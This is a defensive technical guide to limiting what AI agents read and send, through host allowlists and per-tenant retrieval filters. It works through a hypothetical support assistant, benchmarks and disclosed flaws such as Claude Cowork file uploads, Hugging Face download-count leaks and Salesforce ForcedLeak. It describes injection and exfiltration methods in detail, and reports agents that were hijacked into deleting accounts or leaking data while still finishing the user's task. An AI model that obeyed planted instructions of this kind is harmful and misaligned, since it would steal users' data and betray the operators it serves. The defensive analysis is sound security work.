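# Source constraints for AI agents: host allowlists and per-tenant retrieval filters

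## Two ways to restrict what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools. It may search a document store or open a web page, then choose its next step based on what it reads. Strangers wrote much of that text, and a few of them may have planted instructions in it, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Nobody has yet found a way to make a model immune to it, so people who run agents also look for protection outside the model, such as restricting the sources it can read.

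Two restrictions are common. A host allowlist is a list of host names (roughly, websites) that the agent may contact, and software blocks its requests to any other host. A tenant filter limits document search in a system shared by several customers to the documents that the customer making the request may see. Administrators used both long before language models, to keep office computers off certain sites and to keep customers from seeing each other's records. With an agent, these restrictions also determine whose writing reaches the model.

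### How outside text reaches the model

A language model takes in a single run of text, its context, and continues it. The software around the model builds that context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the user's request, and adds the result of each tool call as it arrives. When a browsing agent opens a page, a tool fetches the page and converts it into a form the model can take in. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four such forms: raw HTML, a simplified Markdown version, the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers build for screen readers) and a screenshot.

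So the model may receive a different page from the one a person sees. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test using a fake council page about bin collections, which contained six instructions to AI assistants, five of them invisible to a human visitor. The instructions in an HTML comment and an image description never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, because a text extractor keeps the words in the HTML and ignores the styling that hides them. This was one person's test on one page, but the cause isn't specific to that page.

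PDFs can also contain text that software can extract but that does not show on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants a five-question algebra quiz. One version had a sixth problem hidden in the file's text layer, and both assistants solved it along with the rest.

A retriever, the component that searches a document store, works on material that the operator has prepared in advance. Software cuts each document into passages, or chunks, and indexes them. When a question comes in, the retriever puts the few chunks that match it best into the context. A planted instruction therefore has to be in a chunk that ranks highly for somebody's question, but *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that malicious text can reliably rank at the top even in a store full of harmless documents.

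An agent's injection surface is all the places where someone other than the user or the operator can write text that reaches the model. For a browsing agent, it includes comment sections and forum posts. For a retriever, it includes any document that an outsider sent in. The size of this surface matters more for an agent than for a plain chatbot because an agent can act on what it reads. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), malicious content can then do more than bias an answer.

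### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

In SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, an attacker types a database command into a form field and a badly written application runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no such fix is possible for language models. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process treats commands and values differently.

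Developers label parts of the context by source, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that sources with different levels of trust still end up in one token sequence, which the same network layers process. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates separators, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary.

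Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role labels had little influence on how four models internally represented the source of a text. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict a text's role, such as user or tool output. The training text was identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only from the effect of the label itself. When the researchers then labelled text written in the style of a user's message as tool output, the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered as least user-like, and 70% when it registered as most user-like. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems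 may not behave the same way.

A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents working on a task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the separate detection test.

How often injections succeed depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Chen and colleagues collected most of their injections from live websites. When they replayed the injections unchanged against seven agents, between 0.49% and 4.00% succeeded. They then let an automated attacker rewrite each injection for up to 64 attempts, with feedback on why the last version had failed. Success rose to 30.66% against the most resistant agent, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95.41% against the least resistant. Most real attackers probably get less feedback than that, and the seven agents did not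 include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which faced only the unchanged injections. Still, the gap is large enough that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker.

Training a model to resist prompt injection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not stop them all. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method that cut the success rate of off-the-shelf attacks to below 0.5%. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because an unprotected model failed on them.

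The most favourable result comes from a test commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts against three of its models succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed the figure but wanted more independent confirmation. It need not conflict with the 30.66% for Sonnet 5, because the 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios and ran against a coding agent in a mode that also blocks actions it classes as harmful. The result may not hold for agents without such a check.

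Restricting sources relies on the fact that a model cannot follow text it never receives. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that use web search, where an injection can take effect only after the page that carries it reaches the context. The paper's experiment gives no estimate of how many attacks this prevents, because it confirmed no hijacks in 104 follow-up cases even without the defence. It is harder to know how much hostile text still gets through, and David C warns against relying on keeping it out. Designers should put more weight on fixed safeguards, outside the model, that limit what the system can do.

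### Text coming in and data going out

Opening a web page sends information out as well as bringing it in, because the agent must send the page's full address, or URL, to a server that can record it. In the URL `https://docs.example.com/install/linux?version=4`, the scheme `https` names the protocol, and the host `docs.example.com` names the machine or group of machines that answers. This host is a subdomain of `example.com`, meaning a name under it, and different people may control the two. The path `/install/linux` points to one page on the host, and the query `version=4` passes extra values to it.

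Browsers treat all pages with the same origin as one security unit. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port (the numbered channel on which the server listens, 443 by default for `https`). It does not include the path, and a plain host allowlist ignores the path too, so allowing a host allows every page on it.

Whoever runs the host receives whatever the agent writes into the URL's path or query. A tool that seems only to read can therefore be used for exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists possible routes, including calls to other programs, loading an image, and even a link for the user to click.

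A control may stop data from leaving while still letting prompt injections in. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live request leaves the company's network, so browsing cannot carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, acknowledges that the setting does not keep out injections, which can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file and spoil the answer.

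Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- it has some way to send data out.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an email assistant that receives a stranger's message telling it to collect sensitive mail and forward it. This kind of theft fails unless the assistant reads the stranger's message, has access to the sensitive mail, and can send it to the attacker. The operator can have the assistant process mail from trusted senders only, give it a smaller part of the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. Each measure acts on a different condition and makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

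Willison later advised blocking the agent's ability to send data out, which is usually the easiest of the three conditions to remove without crippling the system. Many operators will find even that hard. A writer from the security company Sophos argues in SC Media that the agents people want read private data, understand outside material and take action, and so tend to meet all three conditions by design.

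The conditions concern theft. An attacker who just wants the agent to give a wrong answer needs only the second condition. For example, one of Saxton's planted instructions asked the assistant to tell the user that a £52 subscription was free.

### A support assistant for 40 companies

A hypothetical software company runs a support assistant for 40 customer companies. Each customer is a tenant, meaning a customer or business unit that shares the system with others. The document store holds 2,500 chunks of support tickets, configuration notes, contracts and other documents for each tenant, 100,000 in all. The assistant may also browse 12 hosts, including the company's documentation site, its public user forum and the documentation sites of products that customers connect to the software. When an employee of one customer asks why a nightly import has stopped working, the assistant searches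 the store, reads the best-matching chunks, opens one or two web pages and writes a reply.

Without restrictions, this assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions. It can read 40 companies' documents, take in text from anywhere on the web, and send information out through any page request.

The host allowlist acts on the second and third conditions. It limits untrusted web content to what 12 hosts carry, and the browser can send URLs only to those hosts. It leaves the private data as exposed as before. The tenant filter acts mainly on the private data. A search for one customer now covers 2,500 chunks, so a successful injection can extract from the store at most a fortieth of what it could have reached without the filter. The filter also removes some untrusted content, because nothing planted in the other 97,500 chunks can enter this customer's context. It does not restrict where the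 agent can send data.

| | Host allowlist | Tenant filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Location: the hosts the agent may contact | Ownership: the documents a search may return for a given tenant |
| Conditions it weakens | Untrusted content; way to send data out | Private data; untrusted content |
| Attacker it stops | Someone who plants text on an unlisted host, or wants data sent to one | Someone at one customer who plants text for another customer's assistant to find, or simply asks for another customer's documents |
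| Attacker it does not stop | Someone who can post on a listed host, or collect data through one | An outsider whose text ends up among the tenant's own documents, for example in a support ticket |
| Where the check runs | In the software that sends the agent's requests, before each request leaves | In the search over the document store, before any chunk enters the context |

The tenant filter also guards against leaks that don't involve injection. Without it, an employee at one customer could ask the assistant what another customer pays, and the retriever might well return the contract.

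Both checks run outside the model because a system prompt cannot enforce them. If an operator writes there that the assistant must use only the 12 hosts and must show each customer only its own documents, that instruction is just more text in the same context as the injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who say that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They want the system to limit the query to the user's permissions during retrieval and to filter the results before they reach the context. An agent should not be able to open a record that the person it acts for cannot open in the normal application.

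A check outside the model can still have gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, allowed outgoing traffic only to a default list of hosts, which included Anthropic's API. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the security firm Prompt Armor used the API to send files to an account an attacker would control. The list restricted which hosts could receive data, but not which accounts on those hosts. An operator can close this kind of gap by blocking uploads to the listed host or by limiting the agent to the operator's own account there.

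An attacker could therefore still steal a customer's data through the support assistant with both restrictions in place. The attacker would post an instruction on the public forum, which is a listed host, telling the assistant to read the customer's own 2,500 chunks and send data from them to a listed host that accepts data from anyone. Posting the instruction may be the easiest step for an outsider, because the allowlist permits forum posts just as it permits the company's own documentation.

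## Who can write on the pages an agent visits

Anyone who sets up or reviews an allowlist should first list who can put text on each host, because people other than the host's owner may write much of what it delivers. A single documentation page can hold an employee's article, a reader's comment, an advertisement and a chat widget run by another company.

### An inventory of writers

| Writer | Where their text appears | What to check |
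|---|---|---|
| Site staff | Anywhere, including parts of the page that visitors never see | Whether contractors or partner companies can publish too |
| Commenters and forum members | Comments, posts, reviews, profile names | Whether anyone can open an account, and whether staff approve posts before they appear |
| Wiki editors | The main text of the page | Who may edit, and whether edits go live at once |
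| Advertisers and owners of embedded frames or scripts | Inside the page, from another company's server | Which other hosts a browser contacts when it loads the page |
| Package authors | The description and instructions for each piece of software in a public registry | Whether the registry reviews packages before listing them |
| Customers of a shared hosting service | Whole pages under the same host name | Whether the host name belongs to one customer or to many |
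| Intruders | Anywhere the staff can write | Old publishing software, and forgotten subdomains that a stranger could claim |

Text from frames and scripts is easy to miss because it is not in the page's own HTML. A frame displays a second page inside the first, usually from another host. Browsers treat the two as separate origins, so code in the frame cannot read or change the page around it, but a screenshot shows the model both. A script from another company runs with the page's own rights, so it can rewrite any text there.

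A tool that downloads only the HTML, without loading frames or running scripts, does not retrieve any of this text. With a full browser, an operator can block most of it by applying the allowlist to requests for embedded content as well as to the pages the agent opens.

### Injections already on the open web

Site staff belong in the inventory because they write most of the injections that researchers have found. The best evidence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an April 2026 study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The study searched about half of the October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many of the 27,860 matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, mostly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 injections. These were on 9,676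 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. Contributors to platforms, such as people who post job adverts, wrote 17.6%, and commenters and other users wrote 1.8%. An allowlist is a list of hosts, and these shares understate how many hosts carry injections from outsiders, because an operator can add the same line to thousands of pages with one server setting. Of the 285 affected hosts, 81 carried an injection from a user and another 25 carried one from a platform contributor, so on 37% of them the injection came from someone other than the operator.

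To study aims and techniques, the researchers added matches from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Few of these injections tried to steal anything:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by asking for random or endless output.
- 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word.
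- 1,521 promoted something, such as a product or a job candidate.
- 13 asked for secrets or for the system prompt.

Some injections had more than one aim, and another 2,632 had no clear aim beyond replacing the model's task. The few theft attempts mainly targeted customer-support agents, which are more likely than crawlers to have access to customer data.

The techniques were crude. About 99% of the injections were just instructions for the model to drop its current task, and 54 wordings accounted for 95% of all cases. Most of the injections were invisible to human visitors. About half were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers do not display. Many agents never pass headers to the model, so the total overstates how many injections a typical agent would read.

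The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarize the page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it was HTML. Part of that difference arose because some models failed on the longer HTML input and produced no summary. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text.

All these counts are lower bounds. The search covered known phrases in text, mostly English, and Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login. The search would also miss a site that shows an injection only to AI agents.

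Google's threat intelligence teams ran a similar search and published the results on the company's security blog. They searched several monthly Common Crawl archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each for common injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Again, most matches were harmless discussions of injection. The real injections included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several sites tried to make an assistant delete the user's files. Google judged that most of these came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

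Between November 2025 and February 2026, Google's detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. The post gives no counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen more cases or many thousands, and three months is a short period for inferring a trend. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, they took identical wording on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. The April study also found a lot of shared wording, but site owners copying the same anti-AI message from one another would produce the same pattern.

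An agent that opened 10,000 pages a day, chosen at random from the April study's sample, would encounter one of the confirmed injections roughly every 12 days. Most would be requests for something like random numbers. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites would probably encounter fewer, because the study found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains.

These figures are a poor guide to attacks on one company's assistant. An attacker with that aim would use new wording and put it where that assistant is likely to look, and neither search was designed to find that. Targeted attacks are therefore a better reason to have an allowlist than untargeted ones, though they are also harder for an allowlist to stop.

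### Why listed hosts still carry injections

An allowlist stops an attacker who sets up a website and waits for the agent to visit. In *IPI-proxy*, which presents a tool for testing agents under an allowlist, Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) argue that this blocks only simple lures. An attacker can still reach the agent through any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget they can write to on an approved domain. Such an attacker controls only a little text but can change it at any time, so a page that was harmless when the operator reviewed it may carry an injection a week later.

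*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents respond to text that an attacker posts on a website. It used working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code and report problems (called issues), and the forum Reddit. Anyone with an account can post on either site. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as open an issue, publish a post or add a comment. They could not change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments.

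Each test gave the agent a harmless task, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and sent it to a page where the attacker had posted an instruction. The researchers combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks per site and two ways of writing the injection, for 84 tests per agent. Another language model judged whether the injection had diverted the agent from its task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal.

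Depending on the model and its setup, the injection diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of tests, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 16.7%. Hijacked agents often clicked the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and expected this protection to weaken as agents improved. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained to give text from tools less authority than the user's request, had the highest rate on both measures. The lowest rates came from GPT-4o with a system prompt that discouraged it from obeying instructions in web pages.

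Five of the 21 attacker goals require the agent to open an address on the attacker's own server, usually with private data in the URL. A host allowlist would block that request. The agent can pursue the other 16 without leaving the site, for instance by deleting the user's project or making the attacker a co-owner of it. One of the 16 is to set up an automatic notification from GitLab to the attacker's server. The agent's allowlist does not apply to that message because GitLab's server sends it.

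WASP also identified anyone who can post a link as a kind of writer, one that most inventories omit. Some agents keep no memory from one step to the next, but their software shows the model the current page's full address. The researchers put their instruction at the end of the link's address, after a `#` sign, where the web server ignores it. The link can lead to a genuine page that only staff can edit. The flaw is that the software passes unchecked text from the address to the model. The fix is to remove everything after the path, both in the page's address and in links in page text, before the model sees them.

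In some ways the benchmark makes attacks easier than they would be in practice. The agent always visited the page with the injection, whereas a real attacker would have to post somewhere the agent is likely to go. In the main results the attacker also knew the user's task. In other ways the benchmark favours the agent. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper about restricting what browser agents may do, objects that WASP covers only two sites with two user tasks each, and that its attacks never adapt to the agent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the completion rates in particular are out of date.

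### What newer tests have found

*MUZZLE* (2026) replaced fixed injections with an automated attacker that searches for ones that work. Its test sites included a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified adverts site. When the agent's task was to browse the forum and reply to posts, the attacker found two complete attacks that made the agent post a scam link. When the task was to manage issues on the code-hosting site, it found one complete attack that made the agent delete the user's account on the forum.

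These are counts of attacks found, not success rates. The account deletion still matters for an allowlist because it shows that text on one listed host can cause damage on another. Listing a site with careless moderation exposes every other listed site where the agent is logged in, so it is not enough to judge each host only by the harm an agent could do there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested shopping agents on a working copy of an online shop. The attacker could write only product reviews, their ratings, and seller-supplied product details. The researchers ran two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the four combinations, injections in the shop's content led the agent to carry out the attacker's harmful action in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs.

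Those rates are far above the 0% to 16.7% in WASP. More capable agents probably explain some of the gap, as Evtimov and colleagues predicted, but the two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly. Wang and colleagues also chose their attacks from a much larger pool, keeping those that were realistic, distinct and easy to score after trial runs on two other models. Attacks selected this way may succeed more often than an average attacker's would. But these attacks did not adapt to the agent either, and nobody had tuned them to the models under test.

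About half of the attacks on the user, such as an unwanted purchase or a leak of personal details, succeeded. The agent usually still finished the job it had been given, so a user who checked only whether the shopping got done would notice nothing wrong. Similarly, an employee might receive a correct answer about a nightly import from the support assistant after it had also followed an instruction in a forum post. Operators therefore cannot rely on user complaints to learn that a listed host has become a source of injections.

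### The writers on 12 hosts

The support assistant may browse 12 hosts. Suppose the inventory shows that only staff can write on seven of them, the documentation sites of the company and of six products that its customers use. Anyone who opens an account can write on the company's user forum, a community wiki and a site where programmers report bugs in a connected product. The other two hosts belong to shared hosting services, where two small software makers keep their documentation. On each service, all customers publish under the same host name, at different paths.

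| What the agent may open | Who could plant text | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The open web | Anyone | A website, or an account on any site that accepts posts |
| All 12 hosts | Still almost anyone | A free account on one of three hosts, or a hosting plan on one of two |
| The 7 staff-only hosts | Staff, suppliers of embedded content, intruders | A job there, a supplier's access or a break-in |

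Restricting the assistant from the open web to 12 hosts removes millions of places where an injection could sit, but it hardly changes who could write one, because an outsider can open a forum account in a few minutes. The outsider still has to get the agent to read the post, and a thread about failed imports would be a good place to try.

The step does make an attack harder in some ways. Forum members usually cannot add headers or hide text with styling, which are the most common methods on the open web. Moderators can delete a post, and an account leaves a record. None of this applies to the two shared hosts, where a customer controls whole pages, including text hidden from visitors. These hosts deserve more suspicion than the forum, even though documentation sites look safer.

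The number of people who can write to the agent drops sharply only when the operator removes the last open host. If the operator removes the two shared hosts but keeps the forum, almost anyone can still write to the agent. If the operator removes all five open hosts, and about 20 people can publish on each of the seven remaining sites, about 140 staff can still write to it. Suppliers of embedded scripts and frames add to that number unless the browser blocks them.

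The seven remaining hosts could still carry injections. A software maker could add a line to its documentation asking AI assistants to recommend its paid plan, much like the self-promotion that Google found. An intruder who takes over one of the sites could write anything. But the attacker who planned to post on the forum now has to break into a company or find an insider. It may be easier to send a support ticket, which can reach the assistant through the document store without touching any of the 12 hosts.

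## Choosing which hosts to allow

An operator has to consider who can receive data through each host, as well as who can write on it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide by the security firm that got files out of Claude Cowork, treats blocking data theft as the main job of an allowlist.

### Start by refusing everything

An operator should start with an empty allowlist and add a host only when the agent's job requires it. The alternative, a blocklist, permits every host it doesn't name, so an attacker can get around it in a few minutes by registering a new domain.

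Some products do not block every host when the allowlist is empty. Codex cloud, which runs OpenAI's coding agent on remote machines, has no internet access by default. For operators who switch access on, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset called "None", an empty allowlist to fill from scratch. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* describes sandboxes (closed-off environments where agents run code) in which an empty allowlist permits every host the operator has not explicitly forbidden. Before adding the first host, the operator should check that the agent cannot open an unlisted one.

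The operator also has to decide what happens when the agent asks for an unlisted host. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company lets its own coding agents reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Approval can work when a programmer is watching, but the support assistant should refuse instead, because the person in the conversation is a customer's employee who has no reason to know whether a host is safe.

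### How much one entry should cover

An entry can cover one exact host, a domain with all its subdomains, or only certain paths on a host. Suppose the support company keeps its documentation at `docs.example.com` and its forum at `forum.example.com`. An entry for `docs.example.com` excludes the forum. The entry `*.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain, allows the forum and any subdomain the company adds later.

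A wildcard on a cloud provider's domain is far more dangerous. Amazon and Microsoft give their customers' storage and virtual machines host names under the provider's own domain, and customers can choose part of the name. A developer who wants the agent to read one Amazon storage bucket (a customer's named container for files) might write `*.amazonaws.com`. That pattern also matches every other customer's bucket, and anyone can open an account. An attacker could use their own bucket to serve instructions to the agent and collect the agent's data. PromptArmor gives the same warning about `*.blob.core.windows.net` and `*.cloudapp.azure.com`, which Microsoft uses for storage and virtual machines. The fix is to list the full host name of the bucket or machine the agent needs.

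An exact host name can have the same flaw. Storage services also accept addresses that put the bucket's name in the path, after a host name that all customers share. Anthropic blocks several of these shared hosts in the sandbox covered by its *Network requirements*, but an operator can still allow a bucket whose name is part of the host name.

Restricting an allowlist entry to a path would help with shared hosts, but the software enforcing the rule must be able to read the path, which `https` encrypts. A tool that makes the request itself has the full URL, but a proxy, a program that relays other programs' traffic, can read only the host name unless it decrypts the request. The proxy described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which relays traffic from shell commands in the coding agent Claude Code, decides by host name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot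 enforce path rules.

The same limit applies to rules about HTTP methods, which tell the server what to do. `GET` asks for a page, `HEAD` asks for its headers, and `OPTIONS` asks which methods the server accepts. `POST`, `PUT`, `PATCH` and `DELETE` submit or change something. An agent that only reads pages usually needs only `GET`. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex cloud to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`.

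Blocking methods such as `POST` stops most uploads, but a `GET` request can still carry data in its URL. Google Forms, for example, accepts answers filled in through a link. PromptArmor warns that an attacker can use this to collect data with a `GET` request to `docs.google.com`, a host that many organisations allow so that the agent can read their documents.

### How current products express the list

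The entry `example.com` means different things in different products. It includes every subdomain in the web tools described in Anthropic's *Server tools* and, according to Docker's *Fetch Tool*, in the page-fetching tool of Docker's agent. In the code editor Cursor, it matches only that exact domain. Docker's *Policies* describes the same rule for Docker's separate product for running agents in sandboxes. An operator who copies a list from Cursor into Anthropic's tools therefore also allows the subdomains of every domain on it.

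| Product | What `example.com` covers | Limits on paths or methods | If the operator sets no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | The host and its subdomains | No path limits | Any host, if the URL is already in the conversation |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, for its own web fetch tool | The host, probably without subdomains | No path limits | The user approves new hosts, apart from some that Anthropic pre-approved |
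| OpenAI's Codex cloud | Probably the host and its subdomains | Optional limit on methods | No internet access |
| Docker's agent, for its fetch tool | The host and its subdomains | `GET` only, no path limits | Any public host |

Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can turn on when they use Claude through Anthropic's API, accepts either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. A developer who allows `example.com` therefore cannot also block `forum.example.com`, and has to list only the subdomains they want, such as `docs.example.com`. Host names cannot contain wildcards.

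Entries that include a path, such as `example.com/docs`, work in Anthropic's web search tool but never match anything in web fetch. On an allowlist, this blocks the pages the operator wanted, so somebody will probably notice. The mistake is harder to notice on a blocklist, because the entry blocks nothing and the agent appears to work normally.

The tool fetches only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model cannot make up a URL with private data in it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that some risk remains. URLs in the results of the developer's own tools count as part of the conversation. If the support assistant's retriever is one of those tools, the agent can open a link from a stranger's support ticket unless the domain list blocks it.

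In Claude Code, a rule of the form `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` lets the agent's web fetch tool open that host. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a third-party guide, describes this rule as matching only the exact host, with subdomains needing a separate `*.example.com` rule. Operators should check this in the version they run.

These rules do not restrict shell commands, so a program such as `curl` can still fetch pages. Anthropic warns that rules matching the text of a `curl` command are fragile, because the agent can write the same request in many ways. Limiting which hosts shell commands can reach requires the sandbox, which has its own `allowedDomains` list. That list does not limit the web fetch tool, so an operator has to set both the rules and the list.

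If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the operator sets `failIfUnavailable`. Developers can normally approve new domains themselves, but administrators can set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` so that Claude Code allows only the domains on their own list and blocks all others without asking.

Claude Cowork has a single host setting for its web fetch tool and shell traffic, but Anthropic's *Web tools* states that the setting does not cover web search. Text from an unlisted site may therefore still reach the model as a search result.

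OpenAI's Codex cloud offers a preset called "Common dependencies", a list of 71 domains that programmers often need. It includes `github.com`, `google.com`, `azure.com` and the domains of npm, the main public JavaScript package registry. OpenAI does not specify whether an entry covers subdomains. It probably does, because the preset contains `npmjs.org` but not `registry.npmjs.org`, the host that serves the packages. If so, `azure.com` lets the agent reach any virtual machine that a Microsoft customer has named under that domain. An operator handling private code would do better to start from the "None" preset and add the few registries the project uses. The list does not apply to setup scripts, which run with full internet access before the agent starts.

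On a programmer's own computer, OpenAI's Codex keeps network access off for shell commands until someone enables it. The operator can then use a separate proxy setting to allow or deny each domain.

The fetch tool in Docker's agent can attach a fixed password or access token to every request, which is useful for reading private documentation. Docker recommends always combining this with an allowlist, so that only the intended hosts receive the credential. In the tool, both `.example.com` and `*.example.com` match subdomains of `example.com` but not `example.com` itself.

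### Allowed hosts as a way out

Some of the most useful hosts let anyone publish. Programmers allow npm so that the agent can install packages, but anyone with a free account can publish there, so an injection could make the agent publish private data in a package that the attacker can download. GitHub has the same problem, and PromptArmor adds that an attacker can keep further instructions there for the agent to fetch. Limiting the agent to `GET` blocks the upload, but the agent can still read those instructions.

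Three published flaws show less obvious ways for data to leave through a listed host.

**Claude Cowork and Anthropic's own API.** Cowork leaked files through Anthropic's API, which was on its host allowlist. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a Word document with an injection hidden in tiny white text. The injection supplied an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork used it to upload one of the user's files there. Nobody had to approve the upload. This test used Claude Haiku, but in another test the much stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records the same way.

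The key alone determined which account received the file. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic began updating Cowork's virtual machine after the demonstration, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

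Software outside the sandbox can restrict an agent to the operator's own account by discarding any key the agent supplies and attaching the operator's. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar design that Claude Code uses when sending code to GitHub. A proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to the branch the operator has configured, then adds the real credential itself, so the agent never holds it.

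Anthropic had pre-approved huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, for Claude Code's web fetch tool. The agent could therefore open any page there without asking the user, including pages in an attacker's repositories. The user's restrictions on which tools could run did not apply to these fetches.

An attacker could extract data using only the agent's read requests to Hugging Face. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so the attacker could direct the agent to particular files and recover the data from the download counts. The attacker first had to get a prompt injection into the agent's context. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, classes this as a covert channel and rates its severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. When the entry came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation.

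The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, credits Novee with reporting it and notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix. Operators who write their own lists can avoid the flaw by not allowing an entire site if anyone can publish there and visitors can see the effect of a request. Anyone reviewing a product should also check for hosts its maker has pre-approved.

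**Salesforce and an expired domain.** Agentforce is an AI agent that works with the customer records companies keep in Salesforce. In 2025 the security company Noma found that an attacker could put an injection into a public sales enquiry form, which Salesforce then stored as a customer record. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that enquiry, the agent also followed the injection. It looked up other sales contacts and sent their details out in a request for an image (The Hacker News, *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak*, 2025).

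Salesforce had a Content Security Policy, a list that tells a browser which hosts a page may load content from. The list should have blocked the image request, but one domain on it had expired, and whoever bought that domain would receive the data. Noma told the trade publication Salesforce Ben that the theft would have been impossible without this gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, an attacker could have bought the domain cheaply.

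Salesforce took back the domain. On 8 September 2025, six weeks after learning of the flaw, it began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for the agent's output, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. A domain on an allowlist can change owners without anyone editing the list. Operators should remove entries they no longer need and regularly check who owns the remaining domains and when their registrations expire.

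### Questions to ask of each host

The most important question is whether an outsider can receive data through the host. PromptArmor's guide divides this into narrower questions about a service's customers, uploads and forms. The Hugging Face and Salesforce cases show that counters and expiry dates also matter.

| Question | Where the answer is yes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
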